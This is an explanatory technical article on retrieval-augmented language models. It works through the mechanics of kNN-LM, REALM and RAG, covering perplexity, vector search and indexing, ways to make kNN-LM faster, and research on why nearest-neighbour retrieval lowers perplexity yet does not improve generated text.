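# Retrieval-augmented language models: kNN-LM, REALM and the retriever-and-generator design

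## What is a retrieval-augmented language model?

A retrieval-augmented language model is a program that predicts text using both the weights of a trained neural network and a collection of text that it searches while it runs. An ordinary language model has only the weights, which are numbers set during training. If someone asks it for the currency of the United Kingdom, it has to produce the answer "pound" from weights that were fixed months or years earlier. A model with retrieval can first find a passage about British money and then answer with that passage in its input.

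Three designs from 2019 and 2020 set the pattern for retrieval-augmented language models. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) described kNN-LM, which finds past contexts similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into its prediction. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever, which scores and selects passages, together with a reader, which fills in or extracts the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a pre-trained retriever to a generator, which writes its answer word by word, and called the result RAG. Many people now use "RAG" for almost any system that gives search results to a language model. It is clearer to keep "RAG" for the 2020 model and to spell out "retrieval-augmented generation" for the wider practice.

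### Predicting words

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model assigns high probability to "blue" or "clear" coming next and almost none to "refrigerator". Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. To generate text, the program picks a next token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

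The usual score for such a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the true next token. For a test text of T tokens w₁ … w_T:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. A model that gave four candidates equal probability at each step would get the same score. If the second token's probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity is better, but two perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

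Because the perplexity formula averages logarithms, a very low probability for even one token that occurs raises perplexity sharply, and a probability of zero makes it infinite. The words that followed a thousand similar contexts make up a small part of the vocabulary, and a prediction built from them alone would give every other word a probability of zero. Designs that predict from such retrieved words therefore blend them with an ordinary model's prediction.

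REALM builds on a different task, predicting masked words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid some of the tokens in a passage and trained a network to restore them from the words on both sides, with predictions for 15% of the tokens. In "The ___ is the currency ___ the UK", an example from Guu and colleagues, grammar is enough to fill in "of", but filling in "pound" requires a fact about the world. A masked-word model doesn't define a probability for a whole text, so perplexity in the strict sense is a measure for models that predict the next token.

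### Facts in weights and facts in a store

A network trained on this kind of prediction stores a good deal of factual knowledge. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as one about where Dante was born, and had pre-trained models fill in the blank. The larger BERT model did about as well as a database of facts that a standard tool had extracted from relevant text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained the T5 model to answer general-knowledge questions without looking anything up. They compared this to a closed-book exam, and retrieval to an open-book one.

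Lewis and colleagues call the knowledge in a model's weights its parametric memory, and the searchable text its non-parametric memory. A plainer name for the second is an external store, or datastore. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use different terms in *Memory for Large Language Models*. They class kNN-LM as "explicit" memory, meaning a distinct component with its own means of access. Their "implicit" memory is the running state of a network as it computes, and their scheme leaves out ordinary trained weights. Guu and colleagues had used "implicitly" for those weights.

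The researchers who turned to external stores had three complaints about weights.

When a fact changes, such as who is president of a country, a model that stores facts in its parameters has to be trained further. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) warned that such retraining is slow and can erase what the network had learned before. Roberts and colleagues conceded that their training method did not guarantee that a model would learn a given fact, and that it gave them no direct way to change or remove one. If the model retrieves facts from a text store instead, an editor can update a fact by replacing the page that contains it.

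Knowledge stored in a model's weights also has no source attached. Guu and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to tell what a network has stored, and where. T5 produced realistic-looking wrong answers when its confidence was low, with no sign of where they came from. An open-book system can usually show the text it retrieved. This is useful, but less so than it looks, because a model given a passage may still answer from its weights.

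The last complaint was that a network has to grow to hold more facts. Roberts and colleagues measured how much growth helped at the time by comparing T5 models of different sizes. The largest had 11 billion parameters, fifty times as many as the smallest, which had 220 million. The share of correct answers rose from 25.9% for the smallest to 32.6% for the largest on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 23.8% to 42.3% on the trivia set TriviaQA. Roberts and colleagues viewed the approach more favorably, because their largest models, after extra training on names and dates, came close to or beat most retrieval systems of the day without having to search a whole corpus and then read a long document. The case for an external store therefore depended partly on whether using it, including searching it, took less computation than using a larger network.

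### Finding the right text

Before neural networks took over part of the job, search worked by matching words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains. It gives more weight to rare words, adds less for each repetition, and adjusts for the document's length. BM25 ignores meaning, so it gives the sentence "Britons pay in pounds sterling" a score of zero for the question "What is the currency of the UK?"

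The alternative is dense retrieval, in which a neural network called the encoder turns each piece of text into an embedding. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, and texts that are similar for the purpose at hand have embeddings that lie close together. The program embeds the whole store in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and looks for the stored vectors that best match the query vector. The match is commonly measured by distance or by inner product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. These measures can rank vectors differently. For example, take a query vector q = (1, 1) and two stored vectors, a = (1, 1) and b = (3, 2). By distance, a is the better match, because it is identical to q while b is √5 away. By inner product, b is the better match, because it scores 3 + 2 = 5 and a scores only 1 + 1 = 2. Searching for the largest inner product is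 called maximum inner product search, or MIPS. REALM and RAG use MIPS, while kNN-LM uses distance.

*The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists simple conversions between the measures, so software that searches by one can also search by the other. One conversion turns MIPS into a search by distance by adding a number to every stored vector, so that all of them have the same length, and a zero to the query. In the example, a becomes (1, 1, √11), b becomes (3, 2, 0) and q becomes (1, 1, 0). Now b is nearer to q than a is, which matches the ranking by inner product.

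The size of the datastore is the harder problem. Comparing the query with every stored vector gives exact results but is slow. The main kNN-LM experiment stored 103 million vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so one exact search would take about 105 billion multiplications, and kNN-LM searches again for every token it predicts. At four bytes per number, the vectors would fill about 420 gigabytes. Douze and colleagues report that for vectors this long, the known exact shortcuts are no faster than comparing the query with every vector. In practice, engineers accept approximate search, which may miss some of the true nearest neighbours.

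The program usually relies on an index, a data structure that lets it skip most of the store. One common type groups the vectors into clusters beforehand, each with a centre. The program compares the query with the centres, then searches only the clusters with the nearest ones. Khandelwal and colleagues used 4,096 clusters and searched 32 of them per query. If the clusters were equal in size, that would mean about 809,000 comparisons instead of 103 million, or less than 1%. Real clusters are uneven, which raises the figure. RAG's index is instead a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, so that a search can move from link to link towards the query.

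To save memory, a program can cut each vector into short pieces and replace each piece with the number of the closest entry in a small table of typical pieces. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each vector to 64 bytes this way, which reduces 420 gigabytes to under 7. In *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs*, Johnson, Douze and Jégou (2017) used four graphics processors to link a billion vectors to their approximate nearest neighbours in less than 12 hours. Their software became the open-source library Faiss, which both kNN-LM and RAG use.

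Retrieval can therefore fail in two places. The index may miss some of the vectors nearest the query, and engineers can measure how often this happens by comparing its results with those of an exact search. The encoder may also place the wrong text near the query, which a better index can't fix.

### Answering questions without being handed the page

The main test for REALM and RAG was open-domain question answering, in which the system must answer a question without being told which document contains the answer. In reading comprehension, an easier task, the system gets the right paragraph along with the question.

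The usual score is exact match. A program converts the system's answer and the reference answers to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives credit only if the answer then matches a reference exactly. This is easy to compute but strict. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong, and found that only 93 were clearly wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently from the references, twenty were correct answers missing from the references, and seventeen were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the intended date or article. Correcting for this gave an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with automatic scores of about 35% to 36% for their best models on Natural Questions. They expected a smaller effect on systems that copy answers from a document, so exact match probably puts models that write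 freely at a disadvantage.

### Precursors

The idea behind kNN-LM goes back to the cache models of 1980s speech recognition, which relied on the tendency of words to recur within a document. In *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016), Grave, Joulin and Usunier give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Their version saved the network's recent hidden states, the vectors it computes from the text so far, each paired with the word that came next. At each step it compared the current state with the saved ones, favoured the words paired with the best matches, and mixed the result with the network's own prediction, using an interpolation weight, λ, to set the cache's share. A cache of 2,000 words cut perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9 for a network trained on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia,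 but only from 48.7 to 40.8 for one trained on 103 million.

A year later, the unbounded cache of Grave, Cisse and Joulin kept every past state and used approximate search over all of them. They trained a small network on news from 2007 and tested it on news from 2011. The unbounded cache lowered perplexity from 268.8 to 214.3, while a cache of recent words lowered it only to 265.2. The test somewhat favored the unbounded cache, because the sentences were in random order and the most recent words had little to do with the next ones. kNN-LM, by Khandelwal and colleagues, is nearly the same method, but it fills the store with training text instead of the test text seen so far.

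REALM and RAG descend from systems that retrieve and then read. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced one called DrQA. Its retriever, a word-matching formula related to BM25, chose five articles out of more than five million, and a neural network then marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer. On WebQuestions, another set of search queries, the answer appeared in those five articles for 74.4% of the questions, yet DrQA's exact-match score was 20.7%. Some of those appearances must have been coincidental, but most of the errors clearly came after retrieval. The retriever was also a fixed formula, so the reader's errors could not be used to improve it, a limitation Guu and colleagues set out to remove.

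### The three designs side by side

*Retrieval-based LM*, a 2023 set of tutorial slides, sorts designs by what they retrieve, where the retrieved material enters the model, and how often they search. What a design retrieves largely determines the size of the store it searches. Wikipedia yields about 13 million entries when split into passages and about 4 billion when split into tokens. The table also shows what each design has to train.

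| | What it retrieves | Where this enters the model | What training changes | How often it searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Single tokens, found through the contexts that preceded them | Output: mixed into the next-token probabilities | Nothing beyond the existing language model; λ needs tuning | At every predicted token |
| REALM | Passages | Input: read together with the question or masked sentence | Retriever and reader together | Once per input |
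| RAG | Passages of 100 words | Input: read together with the question or prompt | Query encoder and generator; the passage embeddings stay fixed | Once per input |

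## How does a nearest-neighbour language model predict the next word?

A kNN-LM predicts each token by taking a weighted average of two predictions, one from an ordinary language model and one based on the tokens that followed similar contexts in a stored text.

### Building the store

Khandelwal and colleagues started from a language model that had finished training and left its weights alone. They ran it once over a text. At each position i the network has read a context cᵢ, meaning the tokens up to that point, and the text itself supplies the token wᵢ that comes next. The program saves the two as a pair. The key is f(cᵢ), a vector that the network computes from the context, and the value is the next token:

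store = { (f(cᵢ), wᵢ) for every position i in the text }

A passage containing "the opera Carmen by Bizet" produces one entry whose key encodes everything up to and including "opera" and whose value is "Carmen". The next entry's key encodes everything up to and including "Carmen", and its value is "by". Every position in the text gets its own entry, so if "Carmen" occurs 500 times, it is the value of 500 entries, each with its own key.

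A network computes many vectors while making a prediction, and f could be any of them. Khandelwal and colleagues used a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with 16 layers and 247 million weights. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes the vector at each position separately. They tried six vectors from the last layer as keys, and all six improved predictions, by different amounts. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the model without a store had a perplexity of 17.96 on the validation set, the text set aside for choosing settings. Keys from the network's final output lowered this to 17.07. Keys taken just before the last feed-forward part, after a step that rescales the vector, lowered it to 16.06. They guessed that the feed-forward part contributes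 more to predicting the next word, so the vector that enters it describes the context better.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, repeated the comparison with their own model and got the same ranking. The model's perplexity fell from 21.75 to 19.17 when the keys came from before the feed-forward part, but only to 20.73 when they came from after it.

### From neighbours to probabilities

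To predict the token after a new context x, the network computes f(x) just as it computed the keys, and the program finds the k stored keys nearest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024. Call the squared distance from f(x) to the key of neighbour i dᵢ. The program gives each neighbour a weight of exp(−dᵢ), adds up the weights of neighbours that have the same next token, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

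p_kNN(y | x) = [ Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours i whose next token is y ] / [ Σ exp(−dⱼ) over all neighbours j ]

This is a softmax, the usual function for turning a list of scores into probabilities, with negative squared distances as the scores. The last step mixes the result with the network's own prediction, p_LM:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

In an invented example with only four neighbours, the context ends "her first role was in Bizet's" and the true next word is "Carmen".

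| Next token of the neighbour | Squared distance d | Weight exp(−d) |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 1 | 0.368 |
| opera | 2 | 0.135 |
| Carmen | 2 | 0.135 |
| suite | 4 | 0.018 |

The weights add up to 0.657, and the two "Carmen" entries account for 0.503 of that, so p_kNN(Carmen) = 0.503 / 0.657 = 0.77. If the network alone gives "Carmen" a probability of 0.17 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.77 + 0.75 × 0.17 = 0.32, nearly double the network's 0.17.

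A real case from the 2019 experiments is similar. The test passage described a singer who made her debut "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the network alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, while the neighbours gave it 0.624. More than half of that 0.624 came from a sentence about Gustav Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, which shares little wording with the singer's biography beyond "Bizet's". In other cases the best neighbour is nearly a copy of the test passage. For a passage about a New Zealand rugby team that had "a significant impact on the", one training sentence about the same team's captain accounted for 0.998 of the probability, and other sentences ending in "impact on the" accounted for almost none.

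The exponential makes the prediction sensitive to the scale of the distances, which differs from one network to another. Later versions therefore divide each distance by a temperature τ before taking the exponential. With τ = 10, p_kNN(Carmen) in the invented example drops from 0.77 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 obtained by counting two neighbours in four. Xu and colleagues found that τ = 1, which is the same as no temperature, was close to the best value for the original set-up, so the 2019 experiments lost little by leaving it out. The temperature matters more in other set-ups, and Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, settled on τ = 10 for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights.

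### What a miss costs

If none of the neighbours has the true next token, p_kNN is zero for that token and the final probability is (1 − λ) · p_LM. With λ = 0.25, the probability of "Carmen" would fall from 0.17 to 0.13. This lowers its log-probability by −ln 0.75 = 0.29 nats, where nats are the units of the natural log-probabilities averaged to compute perplexity. That is the largest possible loss for this λ, and it is the same for every value of p_LM. The successful lookup in the example raised the log-probability by ln(0.32 / 0.17) = 0.63 nats, slightly more than the combined loss from two misses.

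For any λ above zero, retrieval raises the probability of the true token exactly when p_kNN is higher than p_LM for that token. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) found that p_kNN was at least as high as p_LM for only 39% of tokens in the WikiText-103 validation set. Retrieval made the other 61% less likely, but perplexity still improved because the gains were much larger than the losses.

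The retrieved neighbours are more likely to miss the next word when it is rare. Khandelwal and colleagues had concluded from reading examples that retrieval helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. Nishida and colleagues checked this quantitatively on a test set they had filled with rare word sequences. Retrieval lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68 overall, but the improvement came from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in a store of 117 million, p_kNN was on average lower than p_LM, and most of the rare target tokens were missing from the neighbours.

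Retrieval does better on rare words in a different kind of test. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, measured how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one. On relative clauses built from rare words, retrieval raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41% to 70%. With common words, accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, so the gap between rare and common words narrowed from 48 percentage points to 25. These results don't contradict Nishida and colleagues, since a model can rank two sentences correctly while giving every rare word in them a low probability.

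### The original experiments

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the method in four set-ups, all with the same network design. "Wikipedia 3B" is English Wikipedia (2.87 billion tokens), "Wikipedia 100M" is a random sample of its articles, and "Books" is a collection of 0.7 billion tokens.

| Network trained on | Text in the store | Tested on | Perplexity without store | Perplexity with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
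| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | Books | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia 100M | Wikipedia 3B | Wikipedia 3B | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia 3B | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The result in the first row is surprising because the store held only text that the network had already trained on. Retrieval added no new information, yet perplexity fell by 2.5 points to the lowest figure then reported for models trained only on that data. Adding Grave, Joulin and Usunier's cache of recent words lowered it further to 15.79, while the cache alone reached only 18.27. The second row was a check that encyclopedia text is not unusually easy to look up.

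A single neighbour gives nearly half the improvement that 1,024 neighbours give. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, report a validation perplexity of 17.96 without retrieval, 17.10 with one neighbour, 16.66 with eight, 16.31 with 64 and 16.06 with 1,024. The best λ was 0.05 for one neighbour and 0.25 for 64 or more, which is consistent with a shorter list leaving out the true token more often.

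The store in the first experiment repeats the training text, so a network that has memorised the text might do the same job. To test this, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network without dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, until it predicted every training token perfectly. On its own it predicted new text poorly, with a validation perplexity of 28.59. Mixing its predictions with those of the original network lowered perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. Mixing in an n-gram model, which counts exact short word sequences, lowered it by 0.2. So neither memorising the text nor matching its exact wording accounts for the store's result.

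In the third row, the network had trained on 100 million tokens and the store covered about 30 times as much text. Together they reached a perplexity of 13.73, while the same network trained on all of Wikipedia 3B, without a store, reached 15.17. A store of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the fully trained network, and perplexity was still falling at the largest store size. In this experiment, retrieving from text worked better than training on it. However, the network had only 247 million weights, and a larger one could have learned more from 3 billion tokens, a question that later scaling studies took up. The store also takes up about 184 gigabytes, at 64 bytes per compressed key, compared with about one gigabyte for the network's weights.

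The last row shows how well the method adapts to a new kind of text. A network trained on Wikipedia did badly on books, with a perplexity of 34.84. Attaching a store made from books cut this by 14 points with no further training. (A caption in the paper puts the gain at 23 points, but that is the difference between 34.84 and the 11.89 of a network trained on books.) The adapted model still did much worse than the book-trained one, but a single network can serve several domains this way, with one store for each.

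The best λ was 0.25 on WikiText-103 and 0.65 for the adaptation to books. At 0.65, a miss adds 1.05 nats to the loss, more than three times as much as at 0.25, which is worthwhile only when the network's own predictions are weak. In a test by He and colleagues, a network trained on news had a perplexity of 106.56 on legal documents. Adding a store of 19 million tokens of legal text, with λ at 0.9, reduced that to 12.64. Training the network further on the same text instead reduced it to 8.61, and the resulting network ran far faster than the one with retrieval. Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022) combined the two methods in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, and reported a perplexity of 7.93 with a fresh store built from the further-trained network.

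### Storage and speed

Xu and colleagues split WikiText-103 into nearly 150 million word pieces, and their store took about 300 gigabytes. Larger networks have longer vectors, which take up more space. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) put the store at 40 terabytes for 5 billion tokens and a 7-billion-weight model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers.

Khandelwal and colleagues built the index for WikiText-103 in about two hours on one processor. Searching it at every token takes more computation. Junxian He and colleagues measured the slowdown on a machine with 32 processor cores and one graphics card, where the network processed 3,847 tokens per second alone and 277 with retrieval.

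Even that speed depends on using approximate distances. Khandelwal and colleagues used the compressed keys only to find the neighbours, then recomputed the distances from the full vectors, which improved validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. When He and colleagues did this by reading the full vectors from disk, each token took more than a second. They used the distances from the compressed keys instead and got a test perplexity of 16.65. The well-known 16.12 therefore comes from a version that is hard to run at a practical speed.

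### Making the search cheaper

He and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the work, and measured each on the WikiText-103 test set.

| Version | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 18.66 | 3,847 |
| kNN-LM | 16.65 | 277 |
| Skipping half of the searches | 16.67 | 530 |
| Merging away 40% of the entries | 16.86 | 446 |
| Shortening vectors from 1,024 to 512 numbers | 16.40 | 991 |
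| All three | 16.67 | 1,835 |

The simplest of these, shortening the vectors, worked best. It uses principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Perplexity improved slightly, though He and colleagues left the reason open. But with fewer than 128 numbers per vector, the model did worse than with no store at all.

Merging makes use of the repetition in a large text. The program goes through the entries and merges each one with its near neighbours that have the same next token, keeping a count s of how many entries the merged entry represents. The weight of a merged entry becomes s · exp(−d). This introduces some error, because the original entries were not all at the same distance. In the invented example, merging the two "Carmen" entries into one at distance 1 would raise p_kNN(Carmen) from 0.77 to 0.83. A cruder form of pruning,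 which grouped each common word's entries into large clusters and kept only the cluster centres, worked less well and gave a worse perplexity than the network alone.

To skip searches, the program has to predict in advance whether a search will help. Junxian He and colleagues trained a small network to choose λ, the weight given to the neighbours, for each context. Its inputs are the context vector, the language model's confidence, and counts of how many different words followed the last few words in the training text. Where the chosen λ is among the lowest, the program sets it to zero and doesn't search. They trained the small network on most of the validation set, because every context in the original training text is already in the store and a search would retrieve that same context. On WikiText-103, the program could skip half of the searches with almost no loss in prediction quality.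 On the legal documents it could skip only a tenth, because the neighbours gave better predictions than the language model on 76% of tokens.

All three methods together made kNN-LM 6.6 times faster, which is still less than half the speed of the network alone.

### Adjusting λ to the neighbours

The small network of He and colleagues chooses λ before the search, so it can't account for how good the results are. Drozdov and colleagues chose λ after the search. They sorted the validation contexts by how close the nearest neighbour was, divided them into 32 equal groups, and found the best λ for each group. At test time the program looks up the λ for the new context's group. This method skips no searches and runs at about the same speed as the original, but it lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50.

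The improvement from adjusting λ depends on having very close neighbours. Drozdov and colleagues rebuilt the store without passages that shared a run of eight or more words with the test text. The original kNN-LM then had a perplexity of 18.05, compared with 18.65 for the network alone, and the adjusted λ lowered it only to 18.03. On a collection of older books, where long repeated phrases are less common, the adjusted λ lowered perplexity from 43.93 to 43.58.

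Choosing how to combine the two predictions for each token could improve on a fixed λ. Xu and colleagues calculated that perplexity in their set-up would fall from 19.17 with a fixed λ to 14.23 if the program could always use whichever prediction gave the true token the higher probability. No real system can reach this, since it requires knowing the true token in advance, but the difference shows how far a fixed λ falls short of the best choice.

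### Following the text instead of searching again

RetoMaton, a system by Alon and colleagues, can skip searches and still use neighbours. If a stored context resembles the current one and the same token follows both, the next positions in the two texts will probably also resemble each other. RetoMaton therefore gives each entry a pointer to the entry that came after it. If the model in the invented example goes on to write "Carmen", the program drops the "opera" and "suite" neighbours and follows the pointers from the two "Carmen" entries, which gives it two candidates for the next prediction without a search.

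Pointers alone can only reproduce sentences that are in the store, so Alon and colleagues grouped the 103 million entries into a million clusters of similar contexts and let the entries in each cluster share pointers. In their example, the store contains "The U.S. president is Joe Biden" and "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joseph Robinette Biden". Because the contexts ending in "is" fall into one cluster, the program can follow the second sentence as far as "is" and then switch to the first, which gives "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joe Biden". When too few candidates remain, it runs a full search and starts again.

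On WikiText-103 this avoided 81% of the searches without increasing perplexity compared with kNN-LM. Alon and colleagues counted searches because running times vary with the hardware. When the program searched at every step and also added the pointers' candidates to the results, perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08. The drop was larger on the legal documents, from 12.34 to 10.49. Legal text is more repetitive, with 62% of the five-word sequences in the validation set also occurring in the training set, compared with 21% for WikiText-103. The method also has an advantage on legal text over He and colleagues' way of skipping searches, which falls back on the network alone, because the network alone predicts that text very poorly.

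### Replacing the store with a second network

The most recent remedy, *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the search with a small network. The researchers built a store, computed p_kNN for every context in the training text, and trained the network to reproduce those probabilities. They excluded each context's match with itself, which would have revealed the next word. When the system runs, the network's prediction replaces p_kNN in the weighted average, so the store is no longer needed.

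Mixing GPT-2 small with a network of 124 million weights, trained to match the neighbours' probabilities, lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 13.36, while an actual kNN-LM reached 15.62. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 14.39 alone, 11.30 with kNN-LM and 10.93 with the small network. OpenAI had kept Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so these gains include the benefit of seeing Wikipedia text at all. A fairer comparison is with a second network of the same size, trained on the same text to predict the next word, which gave 15.95 when mixed with GPT-2 small. The neighbours' probabilities seem to be a better training target than the single word that came next, perhaps because they include several plausible next words.

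In a timing test with a newer model, prediction took 1.28 times as long as the base model with the small network, and 2.17 times as long with kNN-LM. Wei and colleagues used the same idea to replace their 40-terabyte store with a 4-gigabyte network. Training the small network still requires building the full store once and searching it for every training token. The network also holds the text in its weights, as an ordinary language model does, so removing a passage means retraining the network, whereas kNN-LM only needs some entries deleted.

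## Why do nearest neighbours lower perplexity, and does that improve writing and reasoning?

Khandelwal and colleagues conjectured that the store of text helps, even though the network has already trained on it, because learning which contexts are alike is easier than learning which word comes next. For example, someone can know that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to the same titles without knowing any of them. A network that has learned only this similarity places the two contexts close together, and the store supplies the title.

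### The store as a second output layer

Xu and colleagues tested how much of the improvement really needs a store. They began by writing both halves of kNN-LM in the same form. In its last step, an ordinary language model compares a vector h, which represents the context, with a table W that has one row per token in the vocabulary. The inner products are the scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. kNN-LM adds a second table, S, with one row for every position in the stored text:

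p = (1 − λ) · softmax(W · h) + λ · M · softmax( top-k(S ⊗ h′) / τ )

Here h′ is the vector used for the search, and ⊗ is the similarity measure, either inner product or negative squared distance. The top-k step keeps only the k best-matching rows, τ is the temperature, and M adds up the probabilities of rows that have the same next token. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, W had 33,000 rows and S had nearly 150 million, an average of about 4,500 per vocabulary token. The store is in effect a huge output layer whose rows are recorded from contexts instead of learned in training.

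Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the store with a second trained table of only 33,000 rows and kept the rest of the network frozen. For h′, they tried both the vector that the ordinary output layer uses and the one from just before the last feed-forward layer, which kNN-LM uses.

| Mixed with the network's own prediction | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.75 |
| Second output layer, usual vector | 20.69 |
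| Second output layer, kNN-LM's vector | 20.35 |
| Store, exact search | 19.74 |
| Store, approximate search | 19.17 |

Xu and colleagues report that the second output layer with kNN-LM's vector achieved 55% of the store's improvement. A second output layer that uses the *usual* vector already lowers perplexity by 1.06 points, and switching to kNN-LM's vector lowers it by only another 0.34. Most of this part of the gain therefore seems to come from training another output layer after the network is finished, though Xu and colleagues credit it to combining two different views of the same context.

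Surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that a search that misses some of the true neighbours gave better predictions than an exact one. Xu and colleagues suspect that exact search overfits because the store repeats the training text, and that a little imprecision counteracts this. Consistent with this, approximate search helped most with long words and with words that occur in many different contexts. Tuning the temperature also lowered perplexity, in some settings by 3.7% compared with the default of 1. With a tuned temperature and the full store, exact distances became slightly better than approximate ones, as Khandelwal and colleagues had found, but choosing the neighbours approximately still worked better than choosing them exactly.

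A little under half of the improvement remains to be explained by the stored contexts themselves. Perplexity fell almost linearly as the store grew from 5% to 100% of the training text, with no sign of levelling off. Adding rows to the trained table had no such effect, and nine rows per token did slightly worse than one. The neighbours' distances also matter. When Xu and colleagues kept the retrieved tokens but ignored the distances, perplexity fell by at most 0.5, compared with about 2 for kNN-LM in the same test. They also found that the store still helped after they mixed in a second language model.

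The 55% figure compares the sizes of two improvements, and doesn't show that the second output layer and the store correct the same predictions. It also applies only to a store that repeats the training text. An output layer trained on that text can't replace a store of text the network has never seen.

The improvement also shrinks as the network gets better. In Xu and colleagues' tests on WikiText-103, adding a store lowered perplexity from 18.25 to 14.84 for a model with 82 million weights, but only from 10.56 to 9.76 for one with 774 million.

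### Does the model write better?

Lower perplexity may not lead to better writing. Researchers measure perplexity by having the model predict each word of a human-written text from the actual words before it, including those it would have got wrong. When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier words.

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether retrieval improves writing. They gave models the first 100 tokens of 5,000 passages from WikiText-103 and had them write the next 150. They used GPT-2 small, further trained on WikiText-103, with a store of 117 million entries. Retrieval lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They also tested TRIME, a similar design whose network learns during training to use retrieved examples.

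| Measure | GPT-2 small | With store | TRIME, no external store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE, similarity to human text overall (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity of the output according to GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| RankGen, fit with the opening (higher is better) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Overlap of names with the original passage (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
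| Repetition (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Retrieval made no consistent difference. The text written with retrieval was harder for GPT-3 to predict, though this may partly be because it was less repetitive, and repetitive text is easy to predict. The overlap of names didn't improve, which is the most informative result because a store of Wikipedia text might be expected to help with names. With other ways of picking the next token, neither the model with retrieval nor the one without it was clearly better.

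Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the text written without retrieval 51% of the time and the text written with it 49%. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, and a sample this small could miss a modest difference. Their comments describe serious errors in both kinds of text. Plain GPT-2 wrote about a person who was born in 1584 and still alive in 1742, and kNN-LM described a northbound road that curved both northeast and northwest.

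Wang and colleagues give two likely reasons. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct next token in only 42% of cases, close to the 39% that He and colleagues had measured. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, the share was below 40%. A few large gains are enough to lower perplexity, but a model has to choose every word when it writes, so many slightly worse predictions can cancel out a few much better ones. The large gains also matter less in free writing, where a sentence can usually continue with any of several names.

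The other reason is that the neighbours become less useful as the generated text gets longer. Wang and colleagues tracked the entropy of the neighbours' prediction and of the network's own, which measures how widely each spreads its probability over different words. The entropy of the neighbours' prediction rose faster, and the two predictions disagreed more and more. This is probably because the search now starts from text the model wrote, which resembles the stored human text less and less. If the model makes a mistake, retrieval may find passages that fit the mistake.

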